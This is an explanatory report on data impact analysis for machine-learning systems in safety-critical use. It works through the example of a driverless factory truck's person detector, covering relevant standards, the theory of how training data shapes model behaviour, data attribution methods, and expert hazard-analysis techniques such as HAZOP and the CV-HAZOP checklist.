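# Data impact analysis for machine-learning systems in safety-critical use

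## What a data impact analysis is

A data impact analysis identifies how the data used to develop a machine-learning system could make it behave dangerously, and what requirements the data must therefore meet. A machine-learning system learns its behaviour from examples, so a mistake in the examples can cause the same kind of harm as a coding mistake in an ordinary program. Engineers do this analysis, under several names, for cars, aircraft and other machines whose failure can injure people. It is a fairly young branch of safety engineering.

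### A factory truck that must stop for people

An example of a safety-critical machine-learning system is a driverless truck that tows parts around a factory. It has a forward-facing camera and an emergency brake that must stop the truck when somebody is in its path. The developers collected images in which annotators had drawn a box around every worker, and a learning algorithm adjusted a model until its boxes closely matched the annotators' boxes. That model is the truck's ML component, the part whose behaviour came from data rather than from hand-written rules about what a person looks like. The rest of the brake is conventional and consists of a routine that estimates the distance to each box, a threshold and a valve.

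Developers use three sets of images. They fit the model to training data, use validation data to choose between versions and tune settings, and measure the finished model on test data. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025), a framework from the chip-maker Qualcomm, calls for strict separation between the sets. It describes a common way this separation is lost, in which engineers put neighbouring frames from one video into both training and test data. Two such frames show the same worker in nearly the same pose, so a good test score is weak evidence of how the model will perform on workers the camera has not filmed before.

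In machine learning, "validation" means the tuning step, while safety engineers use it to mean confirming that a system suits its intended use. Hawkins (2025) avoids this ambiguity by using the terms "development data", "internal test data" and "verification data" in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, a worked example for the British standards body BSI.

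In use, the truck receives operational data, including live camera images, a map of the aisles, and settings such as the speed limit in each zone. The developers vouch for the truck only within its operational design domain (ODD), a stated set of conditions such as operating indoors, on a level floor, below 8 km/h, on day and night shifts. Within the ODD, they look for hazards, which are states of the system that could lead to harm. The obvious hazard is that the truck keeps moving towards a person the ML component has missed. Braking for a shadow can also be hazardous. In Hawkins's example of a car that reads stop signs, false detections are a safety concern because a car that stops for no reason risks being hit from behind.

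Data properties are the qualities that data must have for safe use. The *Data Safety Guidance* (2026) of the Safety-Critical Systems Club, a professional network of safety engineers, lists 24 of them, including completeness, accuracy and timeliness. A hazard typically arises when one of these properties is lost, and whether it is lost depends on the use. A week-old aisle map may be timely enough for planning deliveries but too old for a truck that has to slow down at a crossing painted yesterday. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), which engineers usually call ISO/PAS 8800, has a shorter list. Abbaspour and colleagues give nine properties from it, including representativeness and the independence of datasets from one another. The club's list has no separate entry for independence. The guidance covers every kind of safety-related data, including railway signal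 layouts and sea charts, and most such data are never split into training and test sets.

### Inputs, questions and outputs

The inputs to the analysis are the hazards of the whole system, the ODD, the intended use and the planned sources of data. ISO leaves hazard and risk analysis to the engineering of the complete vehicle, and the data work starts from its results. This order makes sense because, in the words of the Safety-Critical Systems Club, "data can neither cause nor prevent harm"; harm comes about through a system that uses them. A missing box around a worker is dangerous in the truck's training data, but would be a nuisance in the data for a program that counts canteen visitors.

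The analysts use those inputs to ask which data matter, how those data could be wrong, what would follow, and what to require as a result. Suppose the developers plan to film for two weeks in June, on the day shift. The ODD includes the night shift, so images of people under night lighting matter, and the plan would leave them out. The model might then miss a worker in dark overalls at the dim end of the hall, and the truck would not brake. Abbaspour and colleagues illustrate incompleteness with nearly the same case, a dataset without night scenes for a system that will run at night. Engineers trace such chains of cause and effect with hazard-analysis techniques from older branches of engineering, adapted to datasets.

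The main output of a data impact analysis is a set of checkable data requirements. "The images shall be varied" is too vague to check, so a requirement might instead be "The training data and the test data shall each contain at least 2,000 images of people under night-shift lighting", although the analysts would still have to justify the number. Some requirements concern labels. In his stop-sign example, Hawkins requires every bounding box to contain the entire sign, even where something hides part of it. Under the same rule, annotators labelling the factory images would draw the box around the whole worker even when a pallet hides the legs.

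Some problems cannot be fixed with data, so the analysis also identifies mitigations elsewhere in the design, such as a lower speed at night or a second sensor. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023) sets out both data and design measures in one grid. For each category of data that a system may encounter in operation, from nominal cases to feasible corner cases, the grid lists the likely effects on the model, the resulting requirements, the assurance work needed during learning and the architectural options for containing the problem.

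The analysis leaves a list of known gaps in the dataset. Carter, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Proposing the Use of Hazard Analysis for Machine Learning Data Sets*, want developers to record these gaps and report them to the certification authority. For the truck, the list might include people lying on the floor, whom the developers could not film in useful numbers. The factory's safety manager would want to know that before switching the brake on.

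### Other names for the same work

No standard or official guide appears to define the exact phrase "data impact analysis". The documents that describe the task most fully use other names for it and differ on what it includes.

Carter and colleagues, who write about the certification of aircraft software, call it data hazard analysis, or data hazard assessment when they mean the whole process. They apply it to the data that developers use to train, validate and test a model, and present it as a proposal for the safety community to discuss. An ISO document has a clause headed "Dataset safety analysis". According to Hawkins, the document requires analyses that identify potential insufficiencies in a dataset, their root causes and their potential to violate a safety requirement. That is very close to the definition above, but it covers only the datasets used in development. ISO also limits the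 document to systems in series-production road vehicles, so the factory truck's developers could borrow the method but could not cite the document as the rule for their product.

The Safety-Critical Systems Club's guidance has the broadest scope. Version 4.0, from February 2026, covers data in any form, from specifications to maintenance and disposal records, so it includes the truck's aisle map and speed settings as well as its training images. The Club calls the step of looking for dangerous failures of data properties "data-focussed functional failure analysis" and marks it for further development.

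These differences matter when one team reads another's paperwork, because a dataset safety analysis could be complete in ISO's sense without examining the truck's map. In this report, data impact analysis covers both the development datasets and the operational data.

### Why ordinary software assurance leaves a gap

Safety engineers had ways of checking software long before machine learning. Carter and colleagues describe how aviation developers break high-level requirements down into low-level ones, write code to meet them, and keep links in both directions between the requirements and the code. This works well for the truck's conventional parts. A requirement to stop within a certain distance leads to a low-level requirement about when to open the valve, which a few lines of code then implement. A reviewer can trace any of those lines back to the requirement behind it.

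The ML component breaks the chain of requirements because it may contain millions of numerical weights, and no engineer wrote a requirement for any one of them. Carter and colleagues quote a 2021 statement in which the aerospace standards body SAE International concedes that a neural network may have no meaningful representation of its internal structure, and that developers may be unable to meet the usual objectives for low-level requirements. A reviewer can still inspect the code that runs the network, but that code would be the same whether the model had learned to detect people or forklifts.

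In a machine-learning system, the training data serves as part of the specification. According to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report from the US science academies, a learned component has a set of training examples where a conventional component has a written functional specification. For *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (2023), Heyn, Knauss and colleagues interviewed ten practitioners in the automotive and telecommunications industries and identified 17 underlying challenges. They treat specifying the training data as a way of specifying what the finished system will do. Ten interviews cannot show how common each challenge is, but they suggest that people who build such systems find it hard to specify training data.

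A specification by example is always incomplete. Hawkins's stop-sign case uses a deliberately simplified list of six features, such as rain, fog and glare, each with three or four levels. That gives 1,728 combinations, including impossible ones. Showing each of the dataset's 43 classes of sign once under every combination would take about 74,000 images, but the whole dataset has roughly 52,000. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017), a study of the main functional-safety standard for cars, points out that even a representative training set may contain too few safety-critical cases, because such cases are often rare in practice.

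Testing the ML component against a written performance target is indispensable, but it measures performance only under the conditions in the test data. If the June filming supplied all three of the truck's datasets, then all three lack the night shift, and the model could comfortably meet its target while being poor at detecting people after dark. To notice the absence, somebody has to compare the data with the ODD and the hazards. This seems to me the strongest reason for doing the analysis.

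An ML component can also pass through ordinary safety procedures before anyone has examined its data. Car makers grade hazards by severity, exposure and controllability, and a low grade leaves a component under normal quality management with no special safety requirements. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. The functional-safety analysis gave unintended activation of the feature this low grade because the driver remains responsible. A parallel analysis of performance limits, rather than faults, found that the feature might mistake a nearby road for the motorway and steer the car into a collision. The engineers identified a latent learning problem as one possible cause. The case is an illustration rather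 than a recorded accident, but it shows why a low grade is a poor reason to skip examining the data.

### Before collection, and after a change

Analysts can do a data impact analysis at two points. The natural one is before developers collect their data, when a finding can still change what they film. Carter and colleagues do their analysis at this point so that safety-critical features guide the collection. The National Academies observe that the dominant approach in machine learning instead assumes that the data already exist.

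Some data collection may have to come before the analysis, however, because developers often need a small trial collection to learn how much the operating environment varies. An afternoon's filming in the factory might reveal an unexpected problem, such as reflective vests appearing as white smears under the truck's lamp. Carter and colleagues also list data requirements among the inputs to their analysis, although its findings may well change those requirements. In practice the team does the analysis more than once, and aims to do so before paying for the main collection.

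The other occasion for the analysis is when the data or the conditions of use change. The developers already have evidence supporting the system and need to know which parts of it still hold. The Safety-Critical Systems Club tells them to monitor use for change and to carry out an "assurance impact analysis" where necessary. A related term, "change impact analysis", appears in the title of *Automating Safety Argument Change Impact Analysis for Machine Learning Components* (2022). The change need not involve the model or its datasets. For example, if the factory sends the same truck into a cold store, the people in front of the camera now wear padded coats and hoods.

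### Privacy assessments and data-quality checks

Despite its similar name, a privacy impact assessment is about a different harm, which is what the handling of personal data could do to the people the data describe. In a data impact analysis, the person at risk is anyone in front of the truck, who may not appear in any dataset. Privacy measures can still affect safety. Abbaspour and colleagues note that privacy law may oblige developers to remove identifying details from their data. If the truck's developers blur every face in the training images, the live camera will still show the detector sharp faces. This difference may not affect the detector, but someone should check whether it does.

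A data impact analysis is harder to distinguish from a general data-quality check, since both look for missing and faulty records. A quality check compares the data with a stated rule, while an impact analysis evaluates whether that rule is right given the hazards. For example, one sample requirement from Abbaspour and colleagues calls for at least 10,000 images, all fully annotated. A set of 11,000 fully annotated daytime images would pass their test, even if the system must also work at night. But they also have reviewers trace the requirement back to the system's needs and ask whether the number suits the ODD, which starts to turn the quality check into an impact analysis.

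Another of their sample requirements allows images of pedestrians only if no more than 70% of the body is hidden, so an image with 70.1% hidden fails the test while one with 70.0% passes. This limit may be justified on a public road, because labels for barely visible people are unreliable. In the factory, however, a worker stepping out from behind a rack is more than 70% hidden when the truck should begin to brake, so a dataset could satisfy the requirement and contain no example of that moment.

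## Theory: why training and operational data shape behaviour

Training is a search for the model settings that give the smallest average error on the training data. The factory truck's person detector was trained this way. Much of what a data impact analysis looks for arises because the search minimises an average, and because that average covers only the examples the developers collected.

### Minimising average loss

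Developers first choose a loss function L, which scores each prediction: close to zero when the prediction matches the label, and larger the further off it is. Call the model h, and let the training data be m pairs of an input x and its label y. For the truck, x is a camera image and y is the set of boxes that annotators drew on it. The average loss over the training data, which statisticians call the empirical risk, is

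R_emp(h) = (1/m) × [ L(h(x₁), y₁) + L(h(x₂), y₂) + … + L(h(xₘ), yₘ) ]

The learning algorithm changes the model's weights in many small steps that tend to lower this number. The procedure is called empirical risk minimisation.

The developers want a low risk, which is the expected loss over all the cases the truck could meet, weighted by how often each kind of case occurs. They cannot calculate it because nobody knows those frequencies, so they estimate it with the average loss over a sample. This works well if the examples are independent random draws from the conditions of use. Because training fits the model to its own examples, the average loss on them tends to underestimate the risk, so developers measure the loss again on test data.

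Such an average reflects only the conditions that produced the examples. The June day-shift film contains no night images, so no training step adjusts the model to detect people at night. The model will still give an output for a night image, and that output may be right, but the low average is no reason to expect it to be.

### Why a low average is not enough for safety

Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016), in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, argue that empirical risk minimisation is not always a sufficient objective where mistakes can hurt people. Following the engineering literature, they define safety as reducing both the risk of harmful outcomes and the epistemic uncertainty about them. Epistemic uncertainty is ignorance that more knowledge could in principle remove, such as not knowing how often people lie on the factory floor to reach under a machine. Empirical risk minimisation minimises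 average loss, which addresses risk but does not reduce epistemic uncertainty.

One of their objections is that the sample may come from the wrong distribution. The training data for a surgical robot, for example, often consist of elementary suturing by well-trained surgeons, which may not represent a real operation. Statisticians can correct for such mismatches, but only with some knowledge of the right distribution, which developers may have no way to get.

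Even a sample from the right distribution will leave rare regions empty. In those regions, the output depends entirely on the model's inductive bias, the tendency of a given type of model to fill gaps in one way rather than another. Varshney and Alemzadeh met this problem in a project to predict which IBM employees would resign. One example would be an employee in Australia who had gone 17 years without promotion, with nobody similar in the data. Such rare cases led the team to add manual inspection.

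Empty regions also weaken a common safeguard, which is to have the system hand over to a person when the model is unsure. Developers often judge uncertainty by how close an input lies to the decision boundary, where the model's answer changes. But with no training examples nearby, inductive bias determines where the boundary lies, so the distance to it is a poor measure of uncertainty. The truck's detector could therefore be confidently wrong about a person lying on the floor.

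Varshney and Alemzadeh also point out that a system's average loss reliably approaches its expected loss only over many cases. An advertising system makes billions of predictions, so the two end up close. A system that faces only a handful of dangerous situations may do much worse than its expected loss, even with the best possible model.

Finally, loss measures prediction error, not harm. A standard loss might penalise missing a worker 30 metres away as heavily as missing one 2 metres in front of the bumper. The truck's developers could partly fix this by weighting errors by distance. For a surgical robot, Varshney and Alemzadeh think there are too many possible outcomes for anyone to list, let alone to estimate how harmful each would be.

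These are arguments, not measurements, and they apply more strongly to some systems than to others. The authors acknowledge that little epistemic uncertainty remains where developers have very large training and test sets and can explore the range of inputs. The truck's developers have only two weeks of film, which doesn't meet those conditions.

### Splitting the average by subgroup

The overall error rate is the sum of the error rates in each subgroup, weighted by how common the subgroup is:

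overall rate = (share of group 1 × rate in group 1) + (share of group 2 × rate in group 2) + …

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that the truck's detector misses 40% of crouching people and 1% of everyone else.

| | Share crouching | Share of everyone else | Overall miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test data | 1% | 99% | 0.4% + 0.99% ≈ 1.4% |
| In use | 10% | 90% | 4.0% + 0.9% = 4.9% |

The test result of 1.4% looks respectable but does not show the 40%. If the factory then moves the truck to an assembly area where people often crouch, the miss rate rises to 4.9% with the same model. The calculation assumes that the rate within each group stays fixed, which may be optimistic because people crouching in the assembly area might also be half hidden by the machines they are working on.

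The same arithmetic explains why training tends not to fix the problem. Halving the miss rate for crouching people, from 40% to 20%, would lower the overall rate by 0.2 percentage points. Cutting the rate for everyone else from 1% to 0.8% would lower it by almost the same amount. The two improvements therefore count about equally in an average, although a safety engineer would give more weight to the first.

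It also lets analysts justify the numbers in their data requirements. In a test set of 1,000 people, about ten would be crouching. Even if the detector found all ten, the true miss rate for crouching people could be as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. To support a claim that the miss rate is below 1%, the developers would need to test the detector on about 300 crouching people, filmed independently of one another, with no misses.

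Drawing on work on discrimination, Varshney and Alemzadeh propose that the risk of harm for a protected group should be at most 5/4 of the risk for others. The idea transfers to safety, but their formula needs an adjustment because, as printed, it compares each group's contribution to the overall loss without dividing by the size of the group. In the illustration, crouching people contribute 0.4% and everyone else 0.99%, so crouching people would be well within the limit even though their miss rate is 40 times everyone else's.

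A more direct approach is to set a target for each condition. *Open Problems in Engineering and Quality Assurance of Safety Critical Machine Learning* (Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae, 2018), from the car-parts maker DENSO, gives the example of an environment with 40% fine days, 30% fine nights, 20% rainy days and 10% rainy nights. Each condition would have its own required error rates. The model might have to recognise 90% of pedestrians on a fine day and 85% on a rainy night, for example. If the weather mix changes, the model's average error rate may change, but the requirements for each condition still make sense.

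### From a data defect to a behaviour

Missing cases leave the model to rely on its inductive bias, and they can also distort what it learns from the remaining examples. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, demonstrated this with the records of about 20,000 diabetic patients. Only 24 were children under ten, three of whom were readmitted to hospital within 30 days. Koh and Liang deleted 20 of the children who had not been readmitted, leaving four children, three of whom had been. A model trained on the remaining data wrongly classified many children in the test set. The model's weights did not expose the problem, because 14 of the 127 features had a larger weight than the one marking a patient as a child.

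Wrong labels change the loss that training minimises. If annotators regularly overlook people standing behind racks, detecting those people increases the model's loss, so training pushes it towards overlooking them too. Random mistakes partly cancel out, but the model tends to learn consistent ones. Labels can be consistently wrong because of how they are defined, even when annotators are careful. In the IBM project, the developers labelled everyone still employed as a non-resigner, including people who were about to leave. If the test labels contain the same mistake, the test score won't reveal it, because a correct detection is counted as a false alarm.

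A model may also learn a shortcut, an accidental cue that goes with the right answer in the training data but not in use. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on surgical ink. Doctors had marked lesions they considered cancerous, so the ink indicated their judgement, and a model with the lowest possible loss had to use it. The ink would be missing in practice if the model was meant to help make the diagnosis. The IBM team found a similar cue in contracts that obliged employees of an acquired company to stay for a fixed period. They noticed it because they had insisted on a model made of readable rules.

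Imbalance, as in the crouching example, means that some cases are present in the data but too rare to have much effect on the average loss. Developers can multiply the loss on rare cases, for example by ten. This makes mistakes on crouching people count more during training, but 20 images with a weight of ten still show the same people in the same 20 postures. It also tunes the model as if people crouched far more often than they do, which may cause extra braking for coats and bags on the floor.

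Leakage between training and test data, such as from the neighbouring video frames in Qualcomm's framework, mainly weakens the evidence by inflating test scores. It can also affect behaviour if developers use those scores to choose between versions, because they may pick a model that has memorised particular workers over one that has learned what people look like. They can reduce this risk by splitting the data by recording day or location instead of by frame.

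A clean random split is still a limited test. Kuwajima and colleagues observe that it makes the training and test data alike but leaves their relationship to the operational data unknown. They recommend designing the distribution of the test data from the expected operating environment, then collecting data to match.

That relationship can also change over time. Under distribution shift, the data the truck receives in operation differ from its training data. The mix of cases may change, as when more people crouch. The inputs may look different, for example after a technician fits a new camera. Or a cue may stop meaning what it did, as when yellow vests hang on hooks as often as people wear them. Developers can calculate the effect of a changed mix from subgroup results they already have, but they need new data for the other two. Even a small shift can hurt performance. The National Academies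 describe racing drones that beat the Swiss champion by half a second, then lost easily to human pilots after a slight change to the track.

Fixing one of these defects can change behaviour on other inputs, because the model uses the same weights for every input. Adding images of crouching people may alter how the detector handles standing people. Kuwajima and colleagues cite the principle "change anything, change everything" and advise engineers to meet new requirements by modifying the surrounding system where possible.

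### Same data, same score, different behaviour

The data alone often do not determine what the model does. D'Amour and colleagues call a training process underspecified when it could return many different models that score equally well on held-out data from the same source. The standard analogy is a set of equations with more unknowns than equations, where many solutions fit and the equations give no reason to prefer one.

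Suppose every person in the truck's images wears a yellow vest. A model that detects human shapes and a model that detects yellow vests would both do well on the test data, but the vest detector would miss a visitor in a grey suit. Which one the developers get may depend on the random numbers that set the initial weights, or on the order of the training images.

Underspecification differs from the surgical ink case, where the cue improved the score, so a well-trained model had to use it and another training run would probably have shown the same fault. With underspecification, an equally accurate model without the fault exists, but the process has no means of selecting it over the faulty one. In practice, models trained identically except for the random seed agree on the ordinary test but diverge on a harder one. D'Amour and colleagues looked for this pattern in production-grade systems for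 computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records, and found evidence of it in all of them.

They use three kinds of harder test, called stress tests. A stratified test compares results between subgroups. A shifted test uses data that differ from the training data in a chosen way. A contrastive test changes one thing about an input and checks whether the output changes when it should not. For the truck, a contrastive test could show the same worker in the same pose with and without a vest.

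Underspecification is another reason to request particular data in a data impact analysis. Images of people without vests, and of vests without people, would separate the two explanations that fit the original images equally well. D'Amour and colleagues expect that steering a model towards the intended explanation need not reduce ordinary accuracy, which makes sense if an equally accurate alternative was already available. Underspecification also means that developers cannot assume a stress-test result still holds after they retrain the model on identical data with a new seed. Kuwajima and colleagues therefore want developers to keep the random seeds and initial weights along with the training data, so that they can reproduce the training.

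### Tracing a prediction back to its training examples

Data attribution traces a prediction back to the training examples that influenced it. An example's influence is usually defined as how the prediction would change if developers removed that example and retrained the model. Measuring this directly for each of 50,000 images would take 50,000 training runs. Influence functions, a technique from robust statistics that Koh and Liang adapted to modern machine learning, estimate the change from a single trained model.

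The reasoning has a few steps. Each training example pulls the weights in the direction that would reduce its own loss. At the minimum of the average loss, all these pulls cancel. Removing an example z takes away its pull, and the weights shift until the remaining pulls balance again. The size of the shift depends on how strongly the other examples resist it, and this shows up as the curvature of the average loss. Combining the shift with the sensitivity of a test case z_test gives the estimate:

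change in loss on z_test ≈ (1/m) × ∇L(z_test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here ∇L(z) is the gradient, which lists how the loss on z responds to each weight. H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes the curvature, and H⁻¹ is its inverse. A positive result means that removing z would make the prediction worse.

In the hospital case, Koh and Liang applied the method to a child whom the model had misclassified. Each of the four children left in the training data had 30 to 40 times the influence of the next most influential patient. The method also helped to find wrong labels. After the researchers flipped 10% of the labels in a set of emails, checking the most influential emails first repaired the data faster than checking emails at random or starting with those with the highest loss.

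The derivation assumes that the loss is smooth and strictly convex (bowl-shaped with a single lowest point), that training has reached that point, and that the removal is a small change. Simple models such as logistic regression can meet these assumptions, but neural networks usually do not, because their loss has many low points, developers often stop training early, and H may have no inverse. The common remedy, damping, adds a small constant to the curvature, which makes the calculation possible but changes what it estimates.

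### How the estimates compare with retraining

For logistic regression on images of handwritten digits, Koh and Liang found that the estimates closely matched the results of removing examples and retraining. For a small neural network with 2,616 weights, the correlation was 0.86. They tested only the 100 most influential examples in that case, and continued training from the existing weights instead of starting afresh.

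In a later paper, *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) deleted randomly chosen examples and retrained five types of network from the original starting point. The correlations between estimated and actual changes in test loss ranged from −0.55 to 0.45. Each experiment used only 20 deletions, so the individual figures are rough, but all five are well below the earlier 0.86.

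Bae and colleagues concluded that most of the gap arose because influence functions accurately estimate a different quantity from the one people had assumed. The estimates agreed much better, with correlations of 0.81 to 0.99, with what they call the proximal Bregman response function. This is roughly the result of adjusting the trained model to fit one example less well while keeping its other predictions and its weights close to where they were. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) adopted the same interpretation and extended the method to large language models.

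A safety engineer can use the response function to find suspicious labels, because it measures how much an existing model depends on an example. The aim of a data impact analysis is more often to predict what model the developers would have had with different data, and the classical estimate is unreliable for this in neural networks.

### Attribution methods in 2025 and 2026

Retraining on the same data does not always give the same model. *f-INE* (2025) reports that scores from influence functions and two other popular methods, TracIn and TRAK, vary when only the order of the training data changes. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) accounts for this variation by treating a dataset as the source of a range of possible models. In one small example, removing a certain data point hardly moved the average prediction but greatly widened the spread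 between training runs, so an engineer who looked only at averages would have dismissed that point. The paper also derives influence functions without assuming a convex (bowl-shaped) loss, which helps explain why the method sometimes works on neural networks.

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, instead remove the randomness by fixing the model's starting weights and the order of the data. They then calculate exactly how a tiny change in the weight given to each training example would affect the final prediction through every step of training. To check the method, they repeatedly deleted a random 1% of the training data and retrained. The predicted and actual losses correlated at 0.96 for an image classifier and 0.97 for a language model, Gemma-2B, during fine-tuning. Earlier methods reached 0.25 for the image classifier and did no better than guessing for the language model.

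This is a large advance, but it has limits. Each test case takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. The training process must respond smoothly to small changes in the data, and many standard processes do not. Accuracy falls as the deletions grow towards 20% of the data, and removing the whole night shift could be a deletion that large. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) tries to reduce the computation by recovering the results for many test cases at once.

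Researchers have begun to check attribution for language models against known answers. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, fine-tuned a model with 4 billion weights on invented facts, so that only certain documents could have taught it each one. When a single document stated a fact, the attribution method TRAK found it about 90% of the time. With 50 documents per fact, TRAK found fewer than 10% of them. EK-FAC, a form of influence function, fell from 70% to 45%. Irrelevant documents worded like the question brought TRAK close to zero, while a keyword search did well throughout. Much of the failure occurred because the standard methods average over all the words in a document, and only a few words carry the fact. Changing the loss and counting only the highest-scoring words raised recall by 35 to 72 percentage points.

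Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, removed all the sentences they could find with a given property, retrained, and tested whether attribution pointed to the removed sentences. On average it did, but the results varied by property. Up to 86% of the top ten results had the right property for one grammatical pattern, compared with 30% for another and at most 35% for facts. Many of the other results were indirectly relevant. For facts about two things, such as a capital and its country, most of the top results mentioned only one of them. Removing the sentences that supported the facts lowered accuracy on those facts by less than four points, so the models evidently got much of their information elsewhere. The models were small by current standards, and larger ones may behave differently.

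The finding about repetition seems relevant to the truck, although nobody has tested it on such data here. Factory footage contains thousands of nearly identical frames. Removing any one of them would change almost nothing, so each frame's influence could be tiny even if the frames together determine what the detector does.

*Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) examines systems that affect their own future training data. If the truck saved new training images only when it braked, one early example could change which images it later collected. An estimate of that example's influence based on a fixed dataset would leave out this effect.

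### What theory can settle for a particular large model

Some conclusions hold whatever the size of the model. If a condition in the ODD has no training or test data, the test score does not measure performance in that condition. If the developers know the miss rate in each subgroup, they can calculate the overall rate for any new mix and work out how many test cases they need to support a claim. None of this requires looking inside the network, so an analyst can do it before training begins.

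Theory is much weaker at predicting specific results. The truck's developers cannot use it to predict whether 2,000 night images will bring the miss rate below 1%, or whether the detector will learn to recognise vests or people. The answers depend on the type of model, the details of training and sometimes the random seed. Many developers also start from a network already trained by others on a huge collection of images. An attribution method applied only to the factory images would leave out whatever the model learned from that earlier collection.

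On a large model, attribution is best used to find training examples worth checking. After the detector misses somebody, the developers could rank the training images by influence and check the top few hundred for bad labels or misleading cues. Because a person can check each image, a poor ranking wastes time but does not create false confidence. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) similarly proposes judging attribution for language models by whether it improves decisions about data.

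Using the scores as evidence that a dataset is safe would be much harder to defend. Yu and colleagues note that retraining a large model to check them is prohibitively expensive, and *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which the estimates corresponded only weakly to what happened when researchers reweighted or filtered the data. Even better estimates would not reveal missing data, because attribution ranks only the examples in a dataset. If the developers never filmed the night shift, for example, there are no night images to rank.

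## Expert analysis: tracing data defects to hazards

In expert analysis, a small team works through each item of data, imagining how it could be wrong and working out what the truck might do as a result. The team might consist of a machine-learning engineer, a safety engineer and somebody who works on the factory floor. A supervisor who knows the factory can point out that nobody filmed the night shift, which no attribution method can do. The team does not need a trained model, so it can begin before anyone collects data.

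### The procedure, step by step

Published methods use different forms and vocabulary, but they largely follow the same steps.

1. Start with the hazards of the whole system. For the truck, these include driving on towards a person and stopping suddenly for no reason.
2. List the data and their sources. The truck's list has six items: training images, the boxes that annotators drew, test images, the aisle map, the speed limits, and the camera calibration (the numbers that convert a position in the image into a distance along the floor). The team notes who produces each item and which function uses it.
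3. Ask how each item could be wrong, using a fixed set of prompts. These may be guide words such as "no", "less" or "late", or data properties such as completeness.
4. Follow each defect through the model to the system. The team first asks how the model's output would change, and then what the truck would do with that output. A missed detection may be harmless if a second sensor catches the same person.
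5. Rate the risk, so that the worst defects get attention first.
6. Write a checkable data requirement, or choose another mitigation if better data would not solve the problem.
7. Record the gaps that remain, and repeat the analysis when the data or the plans change.

The team can also work backwards from an accident with a fault tree. The team writes a top event, such as "the truck hits a person", and adds underneath the combinations of events that could cause it. Suppose the truck also carries a laser scanner, so that it hits somebody only if the detector and the scanner both miss them. If each misses 1 person in 100 and their misses are unrelated, both will miss the same person about once in 10,000. But somebody lying on the floor may be below the scanner's beam, and the training images may not show anyone in that position. The two misses are then closely related, and 1 in 10,000 is far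 too low.

### Guide words and data properties

Engineers first used HAZOP in chemical plants, where they combined a guide word with a quantity, such as "no" with "flow", and asked what could cause that deviation and what would follow. For datasets, Abbaspour and colleagues suggest guide words such as "no", "less" and "wrong". For the truck's labels, "wrong" could mean boxes around mannequins in a safety display, and "late" could mean boxes that begin only after a worker has stepped into the aisle.

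The choice of guide words matters because a team that never considers "late" may overlook late data. *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems’ Perception Capabilities* (2022), from the University of York, covers how to choose guide words for systems that sense their surroundings and illustrates the method with a partial analysis of a road vehicle.

The 24 data properties of the Safety-Critical Systems Club can serve the same purpose. For each property, the team asks what would happen if the data lost it. The club gives the properties as a single list. The table below groups them by theme and gives an invented example of a loss for each theme.

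| Theme | Properties | Example of a loss in the truck's data |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness and detail | Integrity, accuracy, resolution, consistency, fidelity | Consistency: one contractor records distances in feet, another in metres |
| Amount | Completeness, continuity, Goldilocks | Continuity: the recorder drops two seconds of film whenever the truck brakes hard |
| Time and order | Timeliness, lifetime, sequencing, priority, availability | Sequencing: frames arrive out of order, so a worker seems to walk backwards |
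| Checking and understanding | Verifiability, traceability, history, format, analysability, explainability, clarity | Traceability: nobody knows which camera took 3,000 of the images |
| Use and removal | Intended destination or usage, accessibility, suppression, disposability | Suppression: the developers withdraw a faulty batch of labels, but a training script still loads it |

With six data items and 24 properties, the team has 144 questions to consider. It can dismiss many in seconds, but some of the rest will lead the team to defects that few people would think of unprompted.

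The Goldilocks property, for instance, means having neither too much nor too little data. The club illustrates its loss with a data bus that linked several safety-critical systems. A faulty transmitter filled the bus with random noise. The receivers checked each message for errors, but the designers had planned for only occasional errors. Several random messages a second passed the checks, causing potentially lethal behaviour. For example, a 16-bit check code lets through about one random message in 65,536, so a bus carrying 200,000 random messages a second would deliver about three that looked valid.

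The club's guidance also covers hazards caused by how a system uses correct data. A ship's electronic chart, for example, can hide small features when zoomed out, even though the chart data contain them. The truck would have a similar problem if its software shrank every camera image to save time, leaving a distant worker only a few pixels tall.

Teams should agree on definitions before they start. The club's table of properties defines accuracy as sufficient detail for the intended use, while its glossary defines it as closeness to the true value. If an annotator draws a box to the nearest pixel but in the wrong place, the box meets only the table's definition.

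### A ready-made checklist for cameras

CV-HAZOP is a free checklist of things that can go wrong in computer vision, so a team using it does not have to think of every difficult lighting condition itself. Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger of the AIT Austrian Institute of Technology report that nine computer-vision experts spent a year on the original analysis and produced more than 900 entries.

The experts began with a model of how information reaches a vision program. Light leaves a source, passes through a medium such as air, bounces off objects and enters a camera, which turns it into digital data for an algorithm. They divided this path into seven locations and described them with 52 parameters, such as the number of light sources or the transparency of the air. They combined every parameter with each of 17 guide words, which gave 884 combinations. Some combinations made no sense and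 others had several meanings, so the experts ended up with 947 entries.

The first rows of the *CV-HAZOP Checklist* cover the number of light sources. "No" light sources means the sensor receives no light, and its own electrical noise can produce a false input. "More" has two entries, one for overexposure and one for a lack of shadows, which can cause errors in algorithms that rely on shadows. "Less" means the light is too faint in parts of the scene. That entry would have led the truck's developers to consider the dim end of the hall.

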